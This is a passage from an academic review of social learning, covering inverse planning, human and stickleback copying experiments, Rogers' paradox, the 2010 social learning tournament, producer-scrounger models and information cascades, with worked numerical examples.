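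Salge and Polani also fixed nine agents at 30% and varied how much the tenth could see. The tenth also did best at about 30%, so an agent acting only in its own interest would settle on the same figure. The population therefore needs no outside rule to keep it there, although a designer could impose one. The 30% figure is specific to this model. Salge and Polani expect that a larger group would collapse at a lower rate of observation, and that an agent adapted to one group could be much easier to mislead in another.

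They also compared what the agents' actions revealed with the least they had to reveal. For ten locations and success rate u of at least 0.1,

RI(u) = log₂ 10 + u log₂ u + (1 − u) log₂((1 − u)/9).

At 0.18, this gives 0.042 bits, exactly the amount in the lone searchers' actions. At 0.32, it gives about 0.26 bits, but the actions of the agents that saw 30% of one another's visits contained about 0.45 bits. Salge and Polani interpret the surplus as a sign that these agents were already passing on false beliefs at the rate of observation where they did best.

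### Learning from demonstrators with other goals

All ten treasure hunters wanted the same thing. When a demonstrator may want something else, the observer has to work out the demonstrator's goal and the state of the world together. The left-right example shows why this is possible. After seeing the demonstrator go left, the observer still could not tell which side was better, but two explanations each rose in probability from 25% to 36%. Either left was better and the demonstrator shared the observer's tastes, or right was better and the demonstrator had opposite tastes.

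Later evidence about the demonstrator's tastes can make its earlier move informative. Suppose the observer sees the demonstrator go left again in a similar choice, where the observer already knows that left is better. The probability that they share tastes rises from 50% to 73%. The observer learned nothing from the earlier move at the time, but can now infer from it a 60% probability that left was the better side then.

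*Inverse planning* does this systematically. The observer assumes that the demonstrator plans sensibly, given what it wants and believes, and asks which goals and beliefs would make its actions likely. Psychologists call the general ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others *theory of mind*. In a common version, θ stands for one possible combination of goal and belief, and Q(s, a | θ) is the cost of the best plan that begins with action a in situation s. The demonstrator chooses actions with probabilities

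P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(−β Q(s, a | θ)),

where a larger β means that it picks the cheapest plan more reliably. This is called a Boltzmann policy. After seeing several actions, the observer multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability that θ gives to each action in turn, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

A few steps can reveal a lot about a demonstrator's goal. Suppose each step loses 3 points and β is 0.5. A step directly away from the goal loses 3 points, and undoing it loses another 3, so a step towards the goal is e³, or about 20, times as likely. The demonstrator can still make mistakes, and the observer can allow for them without rejecting its whole theory of what the demonstrator is doing.

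*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *PsiPhi-Learning* (2021) applies it to a mixed population of demonstrators whose goals and rewards are unknown. For each demonstrator, the algorithm estimates how much the demonstrator cares about various features of the environment, and which of those features it will encounter if it keeps behaving the same way. An observer with different goals can combine the second estimate with its own preferences, whereas plain imitation would copy the demonstrator's goal along with its skill.

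Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. A demonstrator that is still learning may avoid an option because it dislikes it or because it hasn't yet discovered how good it is, so its actions are a less reliable guide to its preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer in this case. They consider learners whose average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero, and learners whose behaviour converges to an optimal Boltzmann policy. In each setting, they either prove guarantees for particular methods of inferring preferences or show that no such guarantee is possible.

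### When to watch and when to explore

Watching takes time, and the demonstrator may be doing something irrelevant. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, built a game to study how people deal with this. The player has to reach one of three treasure chests, some of them behind a red or blue barrier. To pass a barrier, the player needs an amulet of the same colour, which only one of the wizards of that colour has. A computer-controlled expert knows which wizards have the amulets, but the player does not know which chest the expert is after. On each turn, the player either moves or watches the expert take one step, which carries a smaller penalty than moving. The researchers made 27 maps, each in one version where the expert wanted the same chest as the player and another where it wanted a different one. They recruited 222 people, who each played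 ten maps.

The same group followed this with four experiments in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), where watching a step cost 1 point, moving cost 3 and approaching a wizard cost 5. In both studies, a model of the ideal player uses inverse planning to estimate what watching would be worth. In the 2026 notation, the expected cost of watching agent j is

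Q_obs = Σᵢ pᵢ (c_obs Tᵢ + Cᵢ).

Each i is a hypothesis about what agent j wants and believes, and pᵢ is its current probability. Tᵢ is the number of steps the player would have to watch, if that hypothesis were true, to identify the right wizard or rule the hypothesis out. Cᵢ is the player's remaining cost after that. The player watches if Q_obs is lower than the cost of acting at once, and reconsiders after every step.

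For example, suppose the player would lose 40 points by exploring alone, but only 25 if they knew the right wizard. The expert is equally likely to need the same amulet or to be going somewhere irrelevant, and the player can find out which by watching for four steps, losing one point per step. The player would then lose 4 + 25 = 29 points in the first case and 4 + 40 = 44 in the second. The average is 36.5, which is less than 40, so the player should watch. If finding out took twelve steps, the average would be 44.5 and the player should explore alone.

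In the 2025 study, people behaved much as the model predicted. Across maps, the correlation between how long the model predicted players would watch and how long they did was 0.83, compared with 0.8 between one half of the players and the other. On one map, players watched for an average of 2.86 steps before acting. When the researchers added two more wizards, so that the expert's route took longer to interpret, the average rose to 7.0. Players stopped watching after about four steps when they could see that the expert was heading for a chest from which they would learn nothing. When they started close to the wizards and the expert was far away, most did not watch at all.

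Players spent 77.4 points per map on average, modestly fewer than the 86.0 spent by a model that always watched until the expert reached a wizard or stopped. The full model spent 76.7, and a model that inferred goals but ignored the points needed to explore alone spent 78.9. The standard errors were about 4 points, so these averages do not clearly separate the better strategies. The stronger evidence for goal inference comes from when people watched and when they stopped.

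The 2026 experiments tested this more thoroughly. The researchers recruited 321 people and analysed data from 298. The first experiment had one expert and one chest, the second added two chests, the third added a second expert, and the fourth replaced one expert with a novice. The researchers fixed all the model's settings in advance and used a concordance coefficient to compare it with people. This coefficient reaches 1 only if the two sets of numbers are equal, whereas an ordinary correlation can reach 1 even if one set is always twice the other. The full model scored 0.89. Three simpler models, which lacked goal inference, the comparison of costs or both, scored at most 0.21.

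Part of that gap may be due to how Ying and colleagues built the simpler models. The one that compares costs without inferring goals decides once, at the start, whether to watch for a fixed number of steps, so it cannot stop watching early. Being able to stop early might help even an observer with no theory of mind.

Players' choices between watching the novice and watching the expert are better evidence, because a simple rule such as "watch the expert" predicts the wrong choice on some maps. Players knew which agent was the novice but could not see whether a wizard had handed over an amulet. If there were few wizards and the novice was near one, its next steps after the meeting were revealing, because it would go to its chest if it had the amulet and to another wizard if it did not. Players watched the novice on these maps. Where there were many wizards, ruling one out helped little, and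 players watched the expert. They apparently judged what each agent's next steps would reveal, rather than how much the agent knew.

In all four experiments, people watched more than the model predicted. In Ying and colleagues' formula for exploring alone, the player visits every wizard that might have the amulet, although a real player stops on finding it. This makes exploring look less worthwhile than it is, which should push the model towards watching, so the true excess may be larger than the experiments show. The researchers suggest that people watched more out of curiosity, or because they wanted more evidence than the task requires.

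People may also have simpler ways of coping with different goals. In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024) had people in groups of four search for rewards on grids of options, with 14 choices per round. Each player had their own grid, but the grids were correlated at about 0.6, so good options tended to be in the same region although the best one differed. Players saw one another's choices and rewards. The model that best predicted their behaviour treats another player's result as if it were the player's own, but with extra noise. In a simple weighted average, if a player's own results have a variance of 1 and the extra noise adds 3, someone else's result counts for a quarter as much. When the researchers lowered the correlation to 0.1, a model that ignored the other players fitted best.

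An observer can discount evidence in this way without modelling anyone's mind, and the method works for aggregate ratings from strangers. But discounting can only reduce the weight given to evidence. In the left-right example, an observer that discounts a demonstrator of unknown tastes will ignore it, whereas an observer that works out that the demonstrator has opposite tastes can learn from its actions again.

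Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, propose that people learn whom to copy the same way they learn any other rewarded behaviour. In six experiments with 1,941 participants, people adjusted their social learning according to the rewards they had experienced. For instance, someone who is rewarded for copying successful people comes to associate others' success with reward and copies successful people more. This is compatible with the results from the amulet game, where every map was different and players had little chance to learn such associations. People may reason about goals in unfamiliar situations and rely on learned habits in familiar ones.

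Unlike these players, those in *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging* (Wu, Deffner and colleagues, 2025) had to compete with the agents they watched. Alone or in groups of four, 128 people searched a Minecraft field of 400 blocks, a quarter of which hid rewards. A blue splash showed when someone found a reward, but players had a limited field of view, so looking at others took attention away from their own search. In some fields the rewards were clustered, so a splash meant more were probably nearby. In others they were scattered at random, so a splash gave no information about the remaining blocks.

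Players in the random fields kept further apart and saw less of one another than they would have by chance. How much they learned from others, and how strongly they favoured successful players, depended mainly on how their own search was going. Those who adapted most did best. But even in the clustered fields, people in groups did no better on average than people searching alone, once Wu and colleagues had allowed for rewards running out faster in groups.

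## When copying pays

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that copiers can spread without anyone ending up better off, even when watching others is easy and their actions carry information. He was arguing against a common assumption in anthropology, that if the capacity for culture evolved by natural selection, culture must on average help those who have it. His counterexample was an imaginary species, the snerdwump, which has two kinds of member. Learners find out for themselves what suits the environment, which takes time or exposes them to risk. Copiers do whatever a randomly chosen member of the previous generation did, without spending that time or taking that risk.

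In a slightly simplified version, behaviour that suits the environment earns 1 and any other behaviour earns 0. Learning always finds the right behaviour but costs c, so a learner earns 1 − c. The environment changes between generations with probability u, and a change makes every old behaviour wrong. Let p be the share of copiers and q the chance that a copier is right. With probability 1 − p, the copier's model was a learner and therefore right. With probability p, it was another copier, which was right with probability q. Either way, the copied behaviour still works only if the environment has not changed since. Once q has settled down,

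q = (1 − u)[(1 − p) + pq],

which gives

q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

Rogers's own model has an environment with two states, where the wrong behaviour does harm and an outdated behaviour is worth nothing on average. In that model, the same expression gives a copier's expected benefit rather than its chance of being right.

Suppose learning reduces an agent's payoff by 0.4 and u is 0.1. Learners then earn 0.6. The first copier must copy a learner, so it is right 90% of the time and earns 0.9. A copier earns 0.82 when half the population copies, but would earn only 0.31 if 95% did, because hardly anyone would be checking the environment. Copiers therefore spread until p is about 0.83. Everyone then earns 0.6, the same as before there were any copiers.

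When everyone learned, everyone did the right thing, but now that some copy, only two-thirds do. The population makes more mistakes but loses less to learning, and the two effects cancel out, leaving the average payoff unchanged. This result is known as Rogers' paradox. A more stable environment would not raise the payoff either. If u fell to 0.05, copiers would spread to 92% of the population, but everyone's payoff would still be 0.6, because copiers multiply until they do no better than learners. The payoff would rise only if individuals lost less by learning.

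Rogers still thought human culture was plainly useful, and he asked what his model lacked. Snerdwumps do not favour successful individuals or useful behaviours when they copy, they never improve on what they copy, and they cannot choose between copying and learning for themselves based on how good the available information is. Much of the later theory adds one or more of these abilities.

### Copy, check, then learn

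The simplest fix is to let each agent both copy and learn for itself. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed an agent that copies first and learns for itself only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. Suppose that everyone does this, and that checking the behaviour is always accurate and doesn't reduce the payoff. Everyone in the previous generation ended up with the right behaviour, so a copy is right unless the environment has just changed. With the same numbers as before, 90% of agents get a payoff of 1, and the other 10% have to learn for themselves, which reduces their payoff to 0.6. The average payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96.

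Enquist and colleagues found that the strategy is usually evolutionarily stable, meaning a population using it can resist a few newcomers that use another. The exceptions are when copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying reduces fitness much more than individual learning does.

Agents may also stop checking if it lowers their payoff. In a population of checkers, an agent that copies and never checks gets 0.9, because the checkers keep bad copies rare. If checking lowers the payoff by k, the checkers get 0.96 − k, so an agent does better by not checking once k exceeds 0.06. Pure copiers then spread, bad copies become more common, and checking becomes more valuable. If a pure copier gets q, a checker gets q + 0.6(1 − q) − k, so the two do equally well when q = 1 − k/0.6.

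| Cost of a check | Who remains | Everyone's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checkers | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | Checkers | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | Checkers and pure copiers | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | Checkers and pure copiers | 0.67 |
| Above 0.24 | Learners and pure copiers | 0.60 |

If checking reduces the payoff by more than 0.24, the loss exceeds the benefit, and Rogers' paradox returns. A population made up entirely of checkers would still earn more than 0.6 at that threshold, but pure copiers could invade it.

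If agents' checks miss half of the bad copies, some mistakes pass to the next generation, and the average payoff falls to 0.87. If the checks instead reject half of the good copies, the average payoff falls to 0.78, because most copies are good and each false alarm leads to needless learning, which lowers the agent's payoff by 0.4. Pure copiers could also spread in a population with these false alarms, because they would earn 0.9 there.

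How well checking works therefore depends on how quickly and safely the copier can discover a copied behaviour's faults. Rogers gives the example of a rat that learns by trying new foods and sometimes poisons itself. A rat that copies an elder's diet avoids most of this danger, but if one of the elder's foods has since become poisonous, the rat may find out only by eating it.

The order of the steps matters too. *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2010) compares the copy-first strategy with its reverse, in which an agent tries to learn for itself and copies only if that fails. Learning never fails in the example above, so an agent using the reverse strategy would never copy and would earn 0.6. It gains from copying only where learning is unreliable. In the paper's spatial model, both strategies could resolve the paradox. Under some conditions, however, indiscriminate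 copying beat both, and under others it spread even though it pushed average fitness below that of a population of learners.

### Rules for when, whom and what to copy

A *social learning strategy* is a rule for using social information selectively. Laland's *Social learning strategies* (2004) is usually cited for dividing these rules into "when" rules, such as copying when uncertain, and "who" rules, such as copying successful individuals. Other rules specify what to copy, such as the behaviour with the highest visible payoff, whoever performs it. Schultner and colleagues report at least 26 documented strategies.

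"When" rules have had better support in animals. In *Nine-spined sticklebacks exploit the most reliable source*, Van Bergen, Coolen and Laland (2004) gave sticklebacks personal experience of two feeders, then showed them other fish doing better at the feeder they had found worse. The sticklebacks ignored the demonstration if their own experience had been reliable, but followed it if that experience was unreliable or out of date. This is sensible in Rogers' terms, because the fish copy only when their own learning has lost its value.

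Rules based on payoffs are more demanding, but the economist Karl Schlag showed that several of them are *hill-climbing* rules, which let a population converge on the best available behaviour over repeated rounds of copying. One is to copy anyone who does better than oneself. Another, *proportional imitation*, is to copy with a probability that rises with the difference between the demonstrator's payoff and one's own. A third, *proportional observation*, uses only the demonstrator's payoff.

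Kendal, Rendell and colleagues (2009) looked for rules of this kind in *Nine-spined sticklebacks deploy a hill-climbing social learning strategy*. They trained fish for six days with two feeders, one of which usually delivered food more often (an average of 5.11 times per session, compared with 2.89). Fish that had learned to prefer the better feeder then watched other fish feed while the formerly worse feeder delivered more. There were three versions of this demonstration.

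| Deliveries in the demonstration (poorer, richer) | Fish that went first to the feeder shown as richer |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 6 of 25 |
| 0 and 4 | About half of 25 |
| 2 and 6 | 13 of 26 |
| 4 and 8 | 18 of 25 |

In every demonstration, one feeder made four more deliveries than the other, so fish that responded only to that difference would have copied equally often in each. Instead, they copied most when the feeders made four and eight deliveries, even though the contrast was clearest when one feeder gave nothing. The fish evidently responded to how much the successful demonstrators received.

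The evidence is weaker for a strict rule of copying whoever does better. A fish used to 5.11 deliveries should ignore demonstrators that get 4 and copy those that get 6, but about half the fish copied in both cases. Kendal and colleagues suggest that the sight of food at only one feeder was so clear that some fish followed it anyway. This fits the finding that fish that saw this demonstration chose faster and switched feeders less often than those that saw 2 and 6 deliveries, but the explanation was made after the fact.

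The experiment also could not distinguish proportional imitation from proportional observation, because all the fish had the same personal experience. *Learning by proportional observation in a species of fish* (Pike, Kendal and colleagues, 2010) reported that sticklebacks copied with a probability proportional to the demonstrators' payoff. If that is right, a population of fish could converge on the best feeding place even if no fish compares another's success with its own.

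People may be too reluctant to copy. According to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, several independent research groups have found that people in laboratory experiments copy less than would maximise their payoffs. But in the amulet game of Ying and colleagues, people watched the expert more than the ideal player would. Perhaps people like to watch others but prefer to decide for themselves, though the tasks differ too much to be sure.

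### The tournament of 2010

Theorists can analyse only a few simple rules on paper, so Rendell, Boyd and colleagues offered €10,000 for the best social learning strategy and had the entries compete in a simulation (*Why Copy Others?*, 2010). They received 104 entries, mostly from academics.

The simulated world offered 100 behaviours, each with its own payoff. Most payoffs were low and a few were high, and each could change at random from one round to the next. In every round an agent made one of three moves:

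- *Innovate* gave it a random behaviour that it did not yet know, with the exact payoff.
- *Observe* showed it a behaviour that another agent was using, with a noisy estimate of the payoff and some risk of picking up the wrong behaviour.
- *Exploit* used a behaviour that it already knew and was the only move that earned anything.

In each round, every agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying and being replaced by another agent's offspring. Agents with higher average earnings over their lifetimes were more likely to be the parent, and offspring usually inherited the parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. The strategies first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed all together under a range of conditions.

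Innovate and Observe each took one round, so copying lacked the built-in advantage it has in Rogers' model. The winner, *discountmachine*, and the runner-up still learned almost entirely by observing, even though 53% of Observe moves in the first stage taught the agent nothing new, mostly because it saw something it already knew. When Rendell and colleagues rewrote *discountmachine* so that it could learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists.

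Good timing was part of the winner's success. Agents earned nothing while learning, so the best strategies learned little and did it mainly when payoffs had just fallen, a sign that the world had changed. Discountmachine also trusted old information less. It estimated the value of a behaviour whose payoff w it had recorded i rounds ago as

w(1 − r)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − r)ⁱ),

where r is the estimated chance per round that a payoff changes and m is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. If the agent recorded a payoff of 30 ten rounds ago and the average is 10, the estimate is about 22 when r is 0.05 but only 12 when r is 0.2. The runner-up used the same formula, but discountmachine also used it to weigh the future returns from learning against those from exploiting.

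Copying worked because demonstrators selected which behaviours to perform. An agent that exploits normally uses the best behaviour it knows, so observing it reveals a selected behaviour, whereas innovating produces a random one. The payoffs came from an exponential distribution, for which the best of n draws averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the mean of a single draw. If a random behaviour has an average payoff of 10, the best of two averages 15 and the best of five about 23. Rendell and colleagues tested this explanation with modified simulations that removed the demonstrators' selection, and copying then did badly.

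The chief objection to reading the tournament as a general case for copying is that the demonstrators filtered the information for observers. They gained by using their best option, and a behaviour that was good for them was also good for the observer. Observers lose this benefit when a demonstrator is still trying things out or has different goals from theirs. The tournament also did not let agents choose whom to copy, since they could not recognise one another.

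The filter made copying surprisingly robust. Copying still won when the observed payoffs were too noisy to be useful, because the demonstrator's choice was itself informative. When discountmachine competed against its innovate-only version, payoffs had to change with a probability of about 50% per round before the innovator could establish itself. In Rogers' model, by contrast, some individual learners always survive.

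But the winning strategies relied on other agents to discover new behaviours. Strategies that did well in the tournament tended to produce low average payoffs when everyone used them, and agents in the mixed population earned less than some lower-ranked strategies earned alone. Without innovators, pure copiers got new behaviours only through copying errors. When Rendell and colleagues switched off the kind of error that produced new behaviours, populations of pure copiers could not keep their payoffs high. The tournament thus reversed Rogers' prediction about how much learning survives, but it was consistent with his main point that a strategy can win without benefiting its population.

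### When the demonstrator is still eating

Unlike many animals, Rogers' snerdwumps and the tournament's agents got the same benefit from a behaviour however many others used it. An animal that copies others' choice of feeding site arrives where they are already eating, and it may get less than they did because it has to share. The sticklebacks in the laboratory didn't face this competition either, because the experimenters removed the demonstrators before the observer chose.

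Behavioural ecologists study the sharing of finds as a contest between *producers*, which search for food, and *scroungers*, which wait for others to find it and then join them. Barnard and Sibly published a general model of this contest in 1981 and applied it to captive flocks of house sparrows. A small example shows how it works. Ten birds feed together, and each producer finds one clump of 10 seeds an hour. It eats 2 seeds before the scroungers arrive, and then they and the producer share the other 8 equally. With S scroungers in the flock, the hourly payoffs are

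producer: 2 + 8/(S + 1)

scrounger: (10 − S) × 8/(S + 1).

If no bird scrounges, each gets 10 seeds. A single scrounger would get 36, while each of the nine producers it follows would get 6. Scrounging therefore spreads until there are seven scroungers and three producers. Each bird then gets 3 seeds instead of 10, because only three birds are looking for food.

Copiers in Rogers' model also spread until copying has no advantage over learning, but they take nothing from the learners, so the average payoff only returns to its level before copying began. Scroungers eat the producers' food, so the average payoff falls below its starting level, in this case by 70%. The size of the drop depends on how much a producer can eat before the others arrive. If it could eat 5 seeds, the flock would settle at four scroungers, and each bird would get 6 seeds.

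Other animals at a site are therefore a reason to go there and a reason to stay away. Ahmad and Yu (2014), in *A Socially Aware Bayesian Model for Competitive Foraging*, built agents that take both into account. An agent at a patch with richness θ and crowding φ finds food on a given turn with probability

1 − exp(−θ/φ).

Suppose one patch has a richness of 7 and another 3. If the foragers split 7 to 3, each has a 63% chance of food at either patch and nobody gains by moving. Ecologists call this the *ideal free distribution*. If too many copy others in going to the richer patch and the split becomes 9 to 1, the chance falls to 54% there and rises to 95% at the poorer patch. Blum Moyse and El Hady (2024), in *Social patch foraging theory in an egalitarian group*, note that real animals often depart from the ideal split.

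Ahmad and Yu's agents do not know how rich the patches are. They see how crowded each patch is, but not whether the others are finding food. They assume that crowds drift towards the ideal division, so they take a large crowd as a sign of a rich patch and combine this with their own success at finding food. These agents choose a patch in one of two ways. A deterministic agent goes where it expects the most richness per competitor, after accounting for the penalty for moving. A stochastic agent picks patches at random, with probabilities proportional to how rich it thinks they are. A third, naive kind of agent ignores the others and attributes all its success or failure at finding food to the patch.

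In simulations with 100 agents and two patches, all three kinds of agent (naive, deterministic and stochastic) reached the ideal division when richness stayed constant, although the naive agents at the poorer patch thought it was the richer one. When richness changed from 6 and 4 to 7 and 3 partway through, only the stochastic agents adjusted. Ahmad and Yu explain that the deterministic agents trusted the crowd too much and the naive agents ignored it.

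That may be so, but the stochastic agents also kept moving between the patches, so they kept gathering personal information about both. Ahmad and Yu did not report testing naive agents that chose at random in the same way, so their comparison cannot separate the value of watching the crowd from the value of continuing to explore. Watching the crowd was not enough on its own, because the deterministic agents also saw the crowds and failed to adjust.

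## How copying can stop a group from learning

A group can stop learning even when every member gives the right weight to what others do. Two economic models from 1992 show how this happens. One is by Abhijit Banerjee, and the other is from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. In both, agents choose one after another, and each sees what earlier agents chose but not how those choices turned out.

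### A queue of diners

Suppose a town has two restaurants, the Anchor and the Bell, and one is better. Diners arrive one at a time, with no idea at first which one it is. Each gets a private tip that names the better restaurant with probability q, independently of everyone else's tip. Each also sees where all the earlier diners went, but not their tips or whether they enjoyed their meals. Diners don't care how crowded a restaurant is, and everyone knows how the others reason. A diner whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own tip, as in the version of the model that the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) starts from.

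Let q be 0.7. The first diner follows their tip, so their choice reveals it. If the second diner's tip disagrees, the two tips cancel out and the second diner follows their own, so the second choice also reveals a tip. Suppose both went to the Anchor. A third diner with a tip for the Bell has, in effect, two tips for the Anchor and one for the Bell. The Anchor is still 70% likely to be better, so the third diner goes there too. A tip for the Anchor would have led to the same choice, so nobody can tell which tip the third diner had. The fourth diner knows this and faces the same decision, as does everyone after. They all go to the Anchor whatever their own tips, which is called an information cascade.

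If the first two diners split, their tips cancel out and the third starts afresh. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one restaurant leads by two. In each pair of diners, there is a 49% chance that both tips are right, a 9% chance that both are wrong and a 42% chance that they disagree. The cascade is wrong with probability

(1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 0.16.

On average, it takes 1/0.58, or about 1.7, pairs of diners to start a cascade, so about 3.4 diners choose before it begins. The average stays below four no matter how unreliable the tips are.

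If the diners had pooled their tips and gone with the majority, they would have been right 84% of the time with five tips, 98% with 25 and more than 99.99% with 101. A cascade is right 84% of the time however long the queue, so thousands of diners in a cascade do about as well as five who pool their tips. The order of the tips also matters. If the first two tips are for the Anchor and the next two are for the Bell, everyone ends up at the Anchor, but if the same four come in the opposite order, everyone ends up at the Bell.

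In their original example, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch had undecided agents toss a coin. With q at 0.7, their formula gives a wrong cascade 25% of the time instead of 16%. A diner whose evidence is balanced loses nothing by tossing a coin, but the toss makes the diner's choice a poorer guide to the tip, which leaves later diners worse off. Economists call this an *information externality* because an agent choosing for its own benefit changes what others can learn.

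### Fragile herds and stubborn ones

Once two diners have put the Anchor ahead, the evidence that everyone can see makes it 84% likely to be better. That probability stays the same however many people follow, because their choices reveal nothing about their own tips. If a critic who is only as reliable as a single tip then recommends the Bell, the probability falls to 70%. The next diner with a tip for the Bell now has equally strong evidence for both restaurants and follows the tip, so the review can end the cascade even after thousands of people have joined it.

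Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch most wanted to explain this fragility. People may also conform because others punish dissenters, because a product is more useful when others have it, or because they like to fit in. But these reasons would make a custom harder to dislodge as more people adopt it, so they make sudden changes of fashion hard to explain.

But a cascade is fragile only if its members realise how little evidence it contains. Suppose a diner sees 12 people in a row go to the Anchor and counts each as an independent tip. This diner will think the Anchor is 99.996% likely to be better, when the right figure is 84%. The treasure hunters in Salge and Polani's model made the same mistake. A diner who reasons correctly would also go to the Anchor, so their choices alone don't reveal the mistake. But if a critic who is right 99% of the time recommends the Bell, the diner who reasons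 correctly switches, while the one who double-counts still thinks the Anchor is more than 99% likely to be better.

### What keeps a group learning

Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, state the condition for a cascade compactly. Let b be the probability, given everything that is public, that the Anchor is better. An agent whose evidence is right with probability q follows that evidence as long as

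1 − q ≤ b ≤ q.

Outside that range, its own evidence cannot change its choice. Someone who controls the quality of people's evidence, such as the operator of a recommendation service, can therefore start or stop a cascade without lying. If b is 0.6 and q is 0.7, diners still use their tips, but if the operator makes the tips vaguer and q falls to 0.55, everyone goes to the Anchor. In a cascade where b is 0.84, tips that are right 90% of the time would lead diners to use their own evidence again. Arghal and colleagues prove that an operator who wants a particular choice will sometimes deliberately make the evidence less precise, even when everyone can see how precise it is.

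Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000 that, in the two-option model, a group eventually settles on the truth if and only if private evidence is *unbounded*, meaning that however strong the public evidence is, some agent may hold private evidence that outweighs it. To see why, suppose public belief settled short of certainty. Agents would then keep choosing against the herd at a steady rate, and more often if the herd were wrong. Anyone who watched for long enough could therefore tell whether the herd was wrong, so public belief could not have settled there.

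With unbounded evidence, then, a herd forms without a cascade. From some point on, everyone makes the same choice, although any of them would have chosen differently with strong enough evidence. The proof does not show that learning is fast, however, and a wrong herd can last a very long time when very strong evidence is rare. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could show whether such evidence is extremely rare or absent. Even with unbounded evidence, learning can fail if agents don't know how well informed their predecessors were and are cautious enough to assume they were very well informed.

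Agents can also keep learning from each other if they can express more than a choice between two options. Suppose each diner publicly states the probability that the Anchor is better and loses points in proportion to the square of the error. Each diner then does best by stating their exact belief. After two votes for the Anchor, a third diner with a tip for the Bell would state 0.70, and one with a tip for the Anchor would state 0.93. Both would have chosen the Anchor, but their stated probabilities reveal their different tips. If the scale stopped at 0.75, however, everyone who was surer than that would give the same answer, and a cascade could form there. In Banerjee's model, agents can pick any point on a line but are rewarded only for the exact right one, so they have no reason to adjust slightly towards their own evidence, and wrong cascades still occur.

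When people can see how others' choices turn out, they keep getting new evidence even if everyone makes the same choice. Suppose a cascade has begun at the Anchor, and passers-by can now see whether customers leave pleased. Customers leave pleased 70% of the time at the better restaurant and 30% of the time at the worse one, so one displeased customer at the Anchor is as strong a piece of evidence as one tip for the Bell. If the Anchor is the worse restaurant, there is a 70% chance that the next customer will leave displeased and end the cascade.

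But outcomes give information only about the options people try. A bad meal at the Anchor is evidence for the Bell here only because exactly one of the two is good. If their quality were unrelated and everyone knew the Anchor was decent, a few early tips against the Bell could keep people away from it for good, and no meal at the Anchor would correct the mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore conclude that people who see enough of others' choices, and perhaps their payoffs, will herd, but not necessarily on the right option.

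A group can also have some members choose before they see what anyone else chose. If the first 25 diners do this, each is right only 70% of the time, but everyone after them can follow a majority that is right 98% of the time. Compared with an ordinary queue, the first 25 make about three more mistakes in total, and each later diner is 14 percentage points more likely to be right. The group makes fewer mistakes overall once about 23 more people have chosen. But the first 25 make all the extra mistakes, so they would look at one another's choices if they could.

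The problem is worse when agents can choose when to act, because each would rather go second. In Zhang's model, which the survey describes, agents differ in how good their evidence is, and all wait for the best-informed one to act. The others then copy it at once, so the whole group depends on one agent's evidence.

The same thing happens in the diners' queue if the first diner is slightly better informed than the rest. Suppose everyone knows that this diner's tips are right 71% of the time. A second diner with a contrary tip has slightly more reason to follow than to dissent, so everyone copies the first diner, and the group is right 71% of the time instead of 84%. The group would do better if its best-informed diner chose later. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, and that US Navy courts still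 use a similar order.

### When uninformed imitators help

Followers in the diners' queue add nothing to what later diners can learn. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) shows that in other conditions, uninformed followers can make a herd better evidence. In its model, agents choose between a safe action and a risky one whose profitability is high or low, and only some agents know which. Agents with a low cost of taking the risky action always gain from it, while those with a high cost gain only if profitability is high. Each agent sees how many of the last m agents took the risky action, but not what those agents knew, what their costs were or what earlier agents did.

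In equilibrium, uninformed high-cost agents take the risky action only if all of the last m agents did. Suppose m is 3, one agent in five knows whether profitability is high, half the agents have high costs, and high profitability starts out 50% likely. Antić and Pei's formula then implies that seeing three risky choices in a row raises that probability to 63% if uninformed high-cost agents never imitate, and to 71% if they always do.

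The difference arises because an agent that sees three risky choices cannot tell whether the run is three choices long or three hundred. Imitation makes runs longer, so the three choices are more likely to belong to a long run, which probably includes many agents who knew the true profitability. If profitability were low, an informed high-cost agent would eventually have refused the risky choice and ended the run.

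Antić and Pei find that when this effect produces several equilibria, every type of agent does at least as well in the one with the most imitation as in any other. The effect disappears when agents see only one predecessor. It can also reverse if uninformed agents must see someone take the risky action to learn that it exists. An adoption after a long gap must then come from an informed agent, and imitation makes such gaps rarer, so it weakens the evidence if most agents have low costs and few are informed. The model also relies on a steady supply of agents who know the truth, so it does not apply to the diners, who have only tips.

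### What people do

Anderson and Holt first documented cascades in the laboratory in 1997, and many experiments have since used similar queues. In a 2010 meta-study of such experiments, Weizsäcker found that people followed their own evidence more often than was best for them, given how others actually behaved. A later analysis with more data and a modified method confirmed the bias but found it was smaller. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports that another study found the bias only when a person's evidence conflicted with others' choices.

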